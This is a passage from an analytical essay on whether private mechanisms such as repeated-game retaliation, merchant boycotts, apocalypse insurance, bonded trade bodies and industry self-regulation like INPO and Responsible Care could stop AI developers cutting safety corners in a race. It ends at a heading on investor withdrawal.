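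Each developer is careful until the other cheats, and then cheats in every later round. Permanent care is worth *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + …, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). Cheating now is worth *T* in this round and *P* in every later one, or *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Care is at least as good when *R* ≥ (1 − δ)*T* + δ*P*, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With payoffs of 5, 4 and 2, the threat works if patience is at least 1/3. If the prize for cheating rises from 5 to 50, patience has to be at least 46/48, or about 0.96. If patience reflects only the chance of another round, the developers must expect the race to last at least one and a half rounds in the first case and 24 in the second. With a new generation of models every three months, 24 rounds is six years.

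Secrecy makes the condition harder to meet. If the rival takes *k* rounds to discover the cheating, the cheat collects *T* for *k* rounds, and δ^*k*, rather than δ, must be at least as high as the limit. With monthly rounds and the original payoffs, a six-month delay raises the required patience from 0.33 to 0.83 a month.

The threat of punishment also works only if the developers don't know which round is the last. The course notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* explain that both players cheat in a known final round because they have no future cooperation to lose. Since both will cheat in that round anyway, the threat can't deter cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

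If a developer can win the whole race by cheating once, no threat of later retaliation will deter it, however patient it is. Even a small chance of winning this way may be enough. Suppose a developer gives each round 0.9 times the weight of the one before, and cheating yields 5 now. With probability *w*, the developer wins for good and gets 50 in every later round. Otherwise its rival retaliates, and it gets 2 in every later round. On a weighted average over the rounds, cheating is worth 2.3 + 43.2*w* and always taking care is worth 4. Cheating is therefore worth more if the chance of outright victory is above about 4%, and greater patience hardly changes this threshold.

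### Which kind of race is it?

The AI race has so far looked like a repeated game. Developers have released one model after another, rivals have caught up, and nobody has won for good. While this lasts, a developer that cheats on a test has a lot to lose from retaliation.

The end of the race may be different, because a developer that expects its next system to automate AI research, and so to build the system after it, may see a chance of a lead that no rival can close. Models of the race often make a similar assumption. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a larger chance of victory. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) finds that copying a rival's last move, which sustains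 cooperation in many repeated games, does not make a short winner-takes-all race safer.

If four developers think a lead will fade within months and a fifth thinks it could be permanent, retaliation will deter only the first four. Retaliation is therefore least reliable against the developer with the highest hopes for its own technology, and late in the race, when the danger is probably greatest.

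Retaliation also brings back the danger the norm was meant to prevent. In the earlier example of five developers, the chance of disaster is 23% with one cheat and 67% if the other four retaliate by cheating too. Because retaliation would raise the risk this much, the cheat may bet that the others won't do it.

Laboratory experiments suggest that the formula is a minimum requirement. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 players and 157,170 choices. They estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game that, like the example above, requires patience of at least 1/3.

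| Chance of another round | Cooperation in a player's first game | Cooperation in a player's 15th game |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 81% |

Experienced players clearly cooperate more when another round is more likely, but only half of them cooperate when the chance is 50%, a level at which the threat of punishment should work. Dal Bó and Fréchette found in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that cooperation falls to low levels as players gain experience if the formula rules it out. AI developers will not get to play the race 15 times, so the column for first games, where the chance of another round makes much less difference, may be the better guide.

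### Merchants without courts

A narrower penalty is to refuse to deal with the cheat while continuing to cooperate with everyone else. The best-known examples are medieval. In the 12th and 13th centuries, merchants from much of Europe met at the Champagne fairs, in what is now north-eastern France. They often promised to deliver goods later, and a merchant who broke such a promise might be hundreds of miles away by the time anyone noticed.

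In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) model how such promises could hold without a state. Each side gains 1 from an honest trade. A trader who cheats an honest partner gains α and the partner loses β, and if both cheat they get nothing. Traders change partners every round, so a cheat may never meet its victim again. The next honest trader to meet the cheat therefore cheats it in return, and the cheat must accept this to regain good standing.

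A cheat gains α − 1 now and loses 1 + β in the next round, so deterring it requires patience of at least (α − 1)/(1 + β). The cheat must also prefer to take its punishment now rather than delay it, which requires patience of at least β/(1 + β). If α is 2 and β is 1, both minimums are one half.

This depends on traders knowing who has cheated, which is hard in a large community. Milgrom and his co-authors think that private judges solved the problem. In their model, a trader pays a judge to look up a partner's record before they deal, and only traders who have done so can complain to the judge afterwards. If a cheat doesn't pay the compensation the judge orders, the judge records this and other traders stop dealing honestly with the cheat, so no police are needed. But looking up records, giving evidence, judging disputes and paying compensation must all cost little relative to the frequency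 and profits of trade. A corrupt judge could also threaten to ruin honest traders unless they pay bribes, though Milgrom and his co-authors show that the system can survive some such threats.

The economic historian Avner Greif described a simpler arrangement among the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the 11th century and hired one another as agents abroad. He used letters that survived in Cairo to argue that if an agent cheated one member of the group, none of them would hire him again. The boycott worked because news travelled by letter, because agents earned more inside the group than outside it, and because each merchant expected the others to join in.

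Historians dispute how private these arrangements were. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) argues that public courts enforced contracts at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts and had appointed fair-wardens by the 1170s. By the 1260s the wardens could fine and jail people and confiscate their goods. Towns and the Church also ran courts there, and foreign merchants sometimes chose the town courts over the count's. Public rulers could use exclusion too. After Piacenzans kidnapped and robbed some Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban every merchant from Piacenza unless the victims received compensation. Edwards and Ogilvie have argued elsewhere that the Maghribi traders also used courts.

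The fairs are therefore poor evidence that merchants did without a state. Milgrom and colleagues' model still shows what they would have needed to do so, and AI developers lack much of it. A merchant needed to trade again with the people who would punish him, whereas frontier developers do little business with one another. A merchant who sold a bad bale of cloth could pay for it, but no company could pay for a worldwide disaster. Winning the AI race by cheating might also make a developer so rich that it no longer needed anyone who could punish it, which no single cheat at the fairs could do for a merchant.

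### Paying to punish

People who punish a cheat usually lose something by doing so, so they might leave it to others. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested this in 2002 with 240 students in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project, and each member received 0.4 tokens for every token in the project. A student who kept all 20 therefore ended up with 12 more than if they had put them all in. In half of the rounds, students could also pay one token to take three from another member.

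The groups changed every round, so a punisher could not benefit if the target behaved better afterwards. Even so, more than 80% of the students punished someone at least once. About three-quarters of the students contributed 5 tokens or fewer in the last round without punishment, while more than three-quarters contributed 15 or more in the last round with punishment.

People may also choose such a system. In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 people choose in each of 30 rounds between a group that could punish its members and one that could not. Only about a third chose the punishing group at first, but by the end more than 90% had joined it and were contributing nearly everything they had. Contributions in the other group fell almost to zero.

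Nobody had to force the free-riders to join the punishing group, but they joined because the project paid only that group's members. This makes the result less encouraging for private enforcement than it looks, because if one group of AI developers prevents a disaster, a developer outside the group benefits just as much. The experiment would be a closer match if people in the group without punishment had received the same returns as everyone else. Many of them might then have stayed there.

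People can misuse punishment too. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported on a similar game played in 16 cities around the world. In some of them, players often punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. Average contributions ranged from about 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens. Punishment of cooperators was more common where the rule of law was weak. This is only a correlation, but it casts some doubt on the idea that private punishment can replace the state, since such punishment seems to have worked best where the state already worked well.

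In all these experiments, players had accurate information about what others had contributed, and punishment was cheap. Four punishment points, which cost the punishers a total of four tokens, were enough to cancel the whole gain from contributing nothing. An AI developer that cheats might gain billions, and its rivals might not be able to take that away however much they spent.

### Slowing a cheat, or helping the careful

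In a race, a penalty can slow a team down instead of fining it, as in the model of voluntary pledges. In the 2020 model by Han and colleagues, this can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the cheat. If both lose as much speed as the careless team had, neither finishes, but punishing still beats carelessness throughout the dilemma zone. In ordinary cooperation games, by contrast, punishment helps only if it hurts the target much more than the punisher.

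A careful team can also help other careful teams go faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, care normally spreads only when the risk of a setback exceeds 78%. If each careful team gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to a careful partner's, a population of such teams can withstand competition from careless ones at any risk above 44%. But a team that accepts help and gives none always does better than one that gives it, so teams rarely help each other in the simulations.

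Rewards do avoid the excessive caution that strong punishment can cause when the risk is low. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions when it is clearly dangerous. Their comparison again counts only the teams' own payoffs, which biases it towards rewards if a disaster would hurt everyone else.

### What private parties can withhold

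Bad publicity can drive away a developer's customers and staff. Losing staff may do more harm, since few people can build frontier systems. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees had the power to discipline a developer, but they used it to restore their chief executive, not to enforce a safety norm. Staff who own shares also have a reason to want their company to win the race.

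Suppliers can slow a cheat more directly. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a few big cloud companies rent them out. A supplier that stopped selling to a cheat could slow it in much the way that Han and colleagues' model requires.

The cheat would keep the chips it already had, though. Suppose each developer would normally double its computing power every year. After six months without new chips, the cheat would have 71% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and after a year it would have half. That penalty is severe in a long race but weak if the cheat needs only a few months to win. A cloud company can act faster, because it can switch off machines that the cheat is using.

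Refusing to supply a cheat fails as a sanction if even one seller is willing. If three cloud companies could each supply the cheat, and each is independently 80% likely to refuse, the chance that all three refuse is only 51%. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, which went offline at once but came back about a month later with another host. A frontier developer would find it much harder than Parler did to replace its computers, but it is also a much more valuable customer. Some suppliers also have conflicts of interest. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google develops frontier models itself. Customer boycotts face some of the same difficulties, and competition law may forbid suppliers or rivals from jointly excluding a cheat.

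Leading developers can also withhold their technology. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft (Stafford and Trager, 2022), models two states racing towards a decisive form of AI. In the proposed bargain, the state that is behind gives up the race and does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

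The deal does not always work, even when both states want to avoid a race. In one example with a very valuable final prize, it holds if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the gap is only one, the other state would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more, the leader has too little to fear from a race and stops sharing. When Stafford and Trager make losing the race less damaging, the deal fails at every gap, because the leader no longer cares enough about winning to secure it by sharing.

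They also find that sharing technology works in some cases where paying money does not. If the leader only pays, it gets further ahead every year, until the other state can no longer threaten to catch up and the leader has no reason to go on paying. The other state foresees this and never agrees. Sharing technology keeps the other state close enough to threaten to catch up. In some cases, sharing works even if the leader cannot tell whether the other state is doing secret research, because the research is expensive and may cause an accident that reveals it.

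Their real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 states could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Alliances also helped keep that number low, and some studies find that civilian nuclear assistance makes states more likely to seek weapons.

Among AI companies, a bargain like this would leave fewer developers racing, but everyone's safety would depend on how careful the leader is. The threat of withholding technology protects the leader from its rivals but does little to restrain the leader. The model also ends once somebody wins, so neither side can punish anything that happens afterwards.

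### Insurance against the apocalypse

An insurer can punish a cheat by raising its premium or cancelling its cover. If a policy pays up to $10 billion and skipping a test raises the chance of a full claim from 1% to 3%, a fair premium rises by $200 million, from $100 million to $300 million. A developer that gains $300 million by skipping the test would still skip it. If skipping the test raises the chance to 5% instead, the premium rises by $400 million and the developer is better off testing, but only if the insurer would find out about the skipped test.

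Ordinary insurance cannot cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect, so an insurer could sell such a policy for almost nothing. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed "apocalypse insurance" to get around this. A developer would have to pay everyone it puts at risk before taking the risk. Soares argues that this fits libertarian principles, because imposing a risk on people without compensating them is a kind of theft.

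If a system had a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, and each person accepted $10,000 for running that risk, the developer would owe $80 trillion, most of a year's world output. That payment values a life at only $1 million. At the same valuation, the developer would owe $800 billion for a risk of one in 10,000 and $8 billion for one in a million. Soares intends the price to stop reckless projects. In practice it would rule out any project with more than a tiny risk, so whether a project could go ahead would depend almost entirely on who estimated its risk.

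The developer would probably argue that the risk is one in a million, and its critics that it is one in ten. A normal insurer has money at stake when it chooses an estimate, but here no later claim would show who was right. Some people would also refuse to sell at any price. Giving each of them a veto would block every project, and letting a majority overrule them would create something very like a state.

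A more basic problem is that nobody has a duty to buy the insurance. Soares imagines that people would refuse to trade with a developer that did not pay. This might work if nearly everyone took part, but a developer could survive with a few large customers and a supplier of chips. To sustain the boycott, its members would need assurance about one another, which the insurance was supposed to provide. Soares does not expect the scheme to happen. He supports an international shutdown of AI development enforced by states, because he thinks no existing private arrangement could do the job.

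### Heavier penalties, fewer members

If penalties are too small, developers could agree to larger ones. Each could deposit money with a trade body, which would keep the deposit of any member it found cheating. But nobody has to join, and a larger deposit makes joining less attractive even to an honest developer, since auditors sometimes accuse the wrong company.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that cheating is worth $300 million, auditors catch half of all cheats, and they wrongly accuse 10% of careful members. Cheating then raises the chance of a penalty from 10% to 50%, so the penalty has to exceed $750 million to deter it. Suppose also that membership is worth $100 million more to a careful developer than staying out, before counting false accusations. These accusations would cost the developer a tenth of the penalty on average, so it joins only if the penalty is below $1 billion.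 The trade body can therefore set any penalty between $750 million and $1 billion.

If membership is worth only $50 million, developers will join only if the penalty is below $500 million, which is too low to deter cheating. Better audits can solve this. If auditors catch 80% of cheats, a penalty of $429 million is enough. Halving the false alarm rate to 5% also works, because careful developers will then accept a penalty of up to $1 billion, and $667 million is enough to deter cheating.

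Developers also differ in how much they could gain by cheating. Suppose membership is worth $100 million again, auditors catch half of all cheats, and one developer would gain $600 million by cheating. With a penalty of $900 million, it joins and cheats. The trade body would have to raise the penalty above $1.5 billion to deter it. At $1.6 billion, the developer would no longer cheat as a member, but it stays out and skips the tests openly. The careful members leave too, because each now expects to lose $160 million to false accusations, which is more than membership is worth.

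A state does not face this trade-off in the same way, because a developer in its territory cannot opt out of the law, although it may be able to move abroad. A private body that wants to use heavier penalties has to make membership more valuable. A safer world does not make membership more valuable, because developers that stay out benefit too. The body would have to offer members something it can withhold from everyone else, such as technology, computing power or access to customers.

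## How other dangerous industries policed themselves

Some private bodies can withhold something valuable from members that break their rules. American nuclear power companies have run one since 1979, and a member that ignores its inspectors may have to pay more to insure its reactors. The nuclear body is probably the most encouraging precedent for private assurance, so it is a good test of premise 4, that private bodies cannot detect and penalize breaches by hold-outs. Chemical manufacturers and companies that make DNA to order have tried something similar, with weaker results. This section compares the three industries by who took part, how breaches were found, what the penalty was, and what state power lay behind the scheme.

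### Nuclear power

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and to obey strict federal ones. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which later studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. INPO's leaders told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, that the industry had been equating safety with regulatory compliance.

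Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. In 2011 there were 26 such companies, with 104 reactors at 66 sites, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). About every two years, a team visits each plant and compares the plant's work with standards that go beyond the legal minimum. Many of the inspectors come from other companies' plants. INPO has about 375 staff, and it expected the industry to lend it another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. The plant receives a written report and a numerical rating, and INPO later checks that the plant has corrected its faults. Between visits, INPO reviews each plant's data for signs of decline.

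If a company does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive, and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

INPO keeps its reports confidential and expects members not to use them for competitive advantage. But at a closed annual conference, its president has shown chief executives each company's latest ratings by name, so those with badly run plants see their results presented in front of their peers. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors, though it also prevents people who live near a plant from reading its rating.

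A bad rating can cost money too. INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the power companies jointly own. A presentation published by the think tank CSIS lists higher premiums, leadership changes and even a shutdown among the possible results of a poor rating or pressure from INPO. Some members challenged INPO's authority in its first five years, and senior executives responded by increasing it.

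No law created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but its power over nuclear plants depended partly on federal law. Jack Devanney, a writer and harsh critic of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, regards INPO as a triumph of private order. He argues that companies founded it because the Price-Anderson Act had made them insurers of one another, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. But Price-Anderson is a federal law, and federal rules also require plant owners to carry insurance. Without those rules, a plant could have stayed out of INPO and run its reactor uninsured.

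### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how far INPO's pressure could reach in the 1980s. In 1984 the NRC found several violations there and proposed a $30,000 fine. That December, INPO's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" and said the problems were longstanding, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. A year later, INPO concluded that the plant was still getting worse.

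Peach Bottom kept running until 31 March 1987, when the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president, Zack Pate, called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to Three Mile Island Alert. The operating company's president and chief executive both left in 1988, and the reactors restarted the following year.

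INPO had therefore found the problem 27 months before the shutdown, which is good evidence that a private body can detect problems that a company would rather ignore. But its pressure did not fix the plant in that time. Pate's criticism probably had more influence once the company needed the NRC's permission to restart.

INPO has also used the regulator directly. According to King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

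The NRC was not an especially strict regulator in the 1980s. It had no guidelines for deciding when to shut a plant, and it left some running with problems much like those of plants it had closed. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, by the watchdog group POGO, accuses the NRC of giving in to the industry and quotes one of the agency's own commissioners from 1985 on its eagerness to block its own work. If these critics are right, INPO deserves more of the credit for the large improvement that followed, since a weak regulator is unlikely to explain it.

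### How much safer did INPO make the plants?

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) gives the most detailed account of INPO's early years. Rees calls the change in the industry's safety standards extraordinary and credits INPO with much of it. A serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all the companies, so each had a selfish reason to want the others inspected. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews, which are good evidence of how people in the industry understood the change but much weaker evidence of how large it was or what caused it.

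American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal (2010). These figures measure reliability, not safety. The two are related, because a plant with fewer faults has fewer emergency shutdowns, but a company could also keep a plant running by putting off repairs. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

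No American reactor has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, but such accidents are rare, so their absence is weak evidence for any one cause. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's lobby group, NEI, lists several possible causes of the industry's better record over the 20 years to 2020: the companies' own safety culture, a strong regulator, INPO, and rules that concentrate on the biggest risks. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an American Nuclear Society interview with an INPO executive, gives most of the credit to the companies' own staff. Every operator is a member of INPO, so nobody can separate these causes by comparing members with non-members.

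### Chemicals

In 1984, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it at the end of the decade. By then the industry needed a better reputation, because the share of the public with a favourable view of it had fallen from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

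The association required its members to adopt the programme, but membership was voluntary. About 130 companies took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, out of roughly 1,500 in the industry. They tended to be large, and owned about a third of the plants. Jennifer Nash points out that a company can enjoy many of a trade association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining.

The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but no targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could have complied with a trivial cut, such as using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently broke the rules, but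 it never did.

King and Lenox tested the programme with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants. They added up each plant's toxic emissions, giving more weight to more dangerous chemicals, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year on King and Lenox's scale, or about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes. When King and Lenox instead compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. But few companies joined or left during the period, so this test could easily have missed a real effect.

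The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but the faster improvement after 1990 came almost entirely from non-members. Their yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than two. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and customers may have turned their attention to companies outside the programme. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than their rivals at the start. Another estimate, for 1988 to 2001, is that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

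The results for accidents are much better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large. The larger estimate assumes that pressure from pollution regulators affected accidents only by making companies join, which is hard to check.

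If both sets of results are right, free-riding may explain the difference. An explosion can kill a company's own workers and wreck its own plant, so advice on preventing one is worth following even if nobody checks. Pollution mostly harms other people, so members would have had to make a sacrifice to reduce it. Responsible Care may have worked only where members already had a reason to be careful.

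### What outside certification added

The association recognised that people did not much trust self-assessment, so from 2005 it required independent auditors to certify every member. This seems like the remedy that the results of the Gujarat trial of pollution auditors would support.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants owned by 566 companies and found no significant effect.

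*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an earlier draft of the emissions study, shows why the method matters. In a simple comparison, emissions fell by 58,000 pounds more at members' plants than at others after certification began. But members' plants had started with much higher emissions, and emissions fell by about the same percentage in both groups. The draft found some signs of a benefit in 2009 and 2010, so certification may have needed longer to work.

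The auditors also checked only that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals. They didn't require any particular level of emissions, so this was the wrong check if the aim was cleaner air. An AI developer could pass a similar audit by showing that it had a committee to decide when to run safety tests.

Government rules also covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, according to Vidovic and colleagues. By the time audits began, non-members had to do most of what had once been expected only of members, which left less for certification to improve.

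Responsible Care does seem to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after a major crisis, but less once the industry had set up its own regulatory body. This protection may have been the main benefit for members. But a programme that reassures the public without reducing pollution also weakens the pressure to reduce it.

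### DNA made to order

DNA synthesis companies make genetic sequences that researchers order online. In 2006, a *Guardian* reporter ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. In 2009, five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check the sequences and the customers for signs of danger. The trade magazine GEN reported that the founders made 80% of all synthesised genes.

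By 2022 the consortium had 23 members, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, puts the consortium's share of the world market at about 80% and infers that roughly one order in five goes unscreened. That inference is rough because some companies outside the consortium may screen, and a share of sales is not the same as a share of orders.

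The consortium's market share also matters less than the number of careless suppliers, because someone who wants to build a virus needs only one. If 23 members have 80% of the market and the average non-member sells a quarter as much as the average member, there are as many suppliers outside the consortium as inside it. The members' names are public, so a buyer with bad intentions knows which companies to avoid. If a member refuses a suspicious order without warning the police or other suppliers, the buyer may still get the same sequence elsewhere. Little is known about how many non-members skip screening or what they sell.

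The consortium also knows less than it should about its own members. A company must show that it can screen orders when it joins, but EBRC found that nobody has to test it again. In a test reported in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, including consortium members. All but two shipped the fragments. Each fragment was harmless alone, and the customers were biosecurity researchers, so the suppliers' mistake was less serious than it sounds. But the test suggests that a company can follow a screening protocol and still miss a buyer who is trying to evade it.

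The state has played a smaller role here than in the other two industries. Most countries do not require screening, according to NTI. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, and a presidential order then made screening a condition of federal research funding. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) explains that another order reversed this in mid-2025 and left the future of screening uncertain. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (February 2026) still described screening as voluntary and argued for uniform standards.

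The funding condition would have affected suppliers that never joined the consortium, but only if they wanted to sell to federal grant recipients. A private buyer abroad could have ignored it.

### Which conditions went with success?

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | DNA synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Every US operator | About a tenth of US companies, with a third of the plants | Companies with about 80% of the world market |
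| How anyone found breaches | Inspections about every two years, and constant monitoring | Self-assessment, then audits of management systems from 2005 | A test on joining |
| Penalty | Embarrassment before peers, dearer insurance, pressure on the board, suspension | Peer pressure, and expulsion in theory | At most, loss of membership |
| Public power behind it | A regulator that can close any plant, and compulsory insurance | Pollution and safety laws that gradually overtook the programme | Mostly voluntary guidance |
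| Result | Large improvement of uncertain cause | No sign of less pollution, but probably fewer accidents | Many more orders screened, with large gaps |

According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, thinks effective programmes need pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, clear and impartial checks, and a way to change their rules. INPO had all of these. Responsible Care added impartial checks in 2005, but they assessed paperwork, and nobody expected the association to penalise companies that failed them.

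INPO also had an easier job because it dealt with a few dozen companies, each of which needed a government licence to operate. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* cites the need for permission to operate as one reason an industry might want to police its worst performers. King and Lenox add that regulation limited economic competition between the power companies, and use Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

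People inside the industry tend to give the federal regulator less credit for INPO's success. Michael Morris, chairman of a large power company, told Claims Journal that chief executives' involvement was the key, and the article also plays down federal authority and costly penalties. Executives are well placed to know what embarrassed them, but they may underestimate a regulator that seldom had to act, because a threat can work without being carried out.

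The oil spill commission gave two examples of what can happen when regulators rely on voluntary programmes. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let big investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended it four years later, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". Electric companies persuaded the government to leave coal ash to a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee burst and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

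That dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also runs nuclear plants and is a member of INPO. It worked under close inspection in its nuclear business but only loose promises in its handling of coal ash. Coal ash and reactors differ in many ways, including how much people fear them, but the contrast makes it hard to attribute the nuclear record only to the good character of the people in charge.

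None of these cases shows private policing succeeding without a state in the background. DNA synthesis comes closest to doing without one, and it has the weakest checks and no way to deal with companies that stay out. Premise 4 therefore still stands on hold-outs. It is less convincing on detection, since INPO's inspectors found the problems at Peach Bottom more than two years before the regulator closed the plant.

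Three cases cannot prove that the state made the difference. INPO had a stronger regulator than the others, but it also had fewer members, more thorough inspections, a shared insurer and a more frightening technology, any of which alone might explain the difference. The cases are also well known, and researchers are more likely to write about an industry after a disaster or a striking success than about one that quietly kept its own rules. Since all three industries operated under working governments, they cannot show what merchants, insurers or rivals might have built without one.

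An AI race would be harder to police than any of these industries. A nuclear plant that skipped maintenance might save money for a year or two, but it could not put every other power company out of business. For most of INPO's early life, its members sold electricity in separate areas and had little to gain from another company's troubles. According to NRC, they kept cooperating after some of them began to compete, which is mildly encouraging. But they were still competing only for shares of local electricity markets. An AI developer that expected to gain a permanent lead over its rivals would care little about getting a bad rating in front of them.

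AI developers also keep more secrets from one another than power companies do. INPO can borrow 650 inspectors from its members because one power company loses little by showing another how it maintains a pump. The kind of standards body now proposed for frontier AI would struggle to borrow engineers from OpenAI to inspect Anthropic, because what they learned might be worth billions to their employer.

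INPO also had more time. It spent about five years establishing its authority, and Peach Bottom ran for 27 months after its bad inspection in 1984. If developers produced a new generation of models every three months, a careless developer could finish nine generations in those 27 months.

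## Buyers and investors who refuse to take part

Customers can punish a careless AI developer by buying from someone else, without inspecting it or belonging to its trade body. Premise 5 is that this fails because some customers will still buy from the cheat. But a few buyers may not be enough to sustain a careless product if it needs a large market to cover its costs.

### How large a boycott has to be

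Suppose a careless product costs *F* to develop and would earn *M* if everyone bought it. If a share *s* of demand refuses it, the developer earns (1 − *s*) × *M*. The boycott therefore makes the product unprofitable only if

(1 − *s*) × *M* < *F*.

If a product costs $20 billion to develop and its market is worth $100 billion, buyers who account for more than 80% of demand must refuse it to make it unprofitable. If it costs only $5 billion to develop, that share rises to more than 95%.

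The developer can also win back some boycotters by cutting its price. Suppose buyers who make up 90% of demand refuse at first, leaving $10 billion in revenue. If a 30% discount brings back a third of them, the developer sells to 40% of the market at 70% of the full price. It then earns $28 billion, which covers its costs if we ignore the cost of running the system.

Buyers also have to know whom to avoid. If they learn about the carelessness only half the time, a developer facing a 90% boycott still expects to earn $55 billion. The developer would expect to lose money only if the chance of exposure were above about 89%.

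Some developers may also want the capability for themselves, for example to speed up their own research. If that is worth $20 billion to a company, it will build the system even if nobody buys it.

A much smaller boycott can enforce a cheap precaution. Suppose a developer would save $300 million by skipping a test and would serve the same $100 billion market either way. If buyers are sure to find out, losing 0.3% of them cancels the gain. Relying on customers probably works best for cheap precautions like this, which may include much ordinary safety work.

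In a race, though, a developer skips the test to take the market from rivals. If it would earn $20 billion as one of five careful companies and $100 billion by shipping first, buyers again have to withhold more than 80% of that $100 billion to make it prefer the test.

### What happened when investors withdrew

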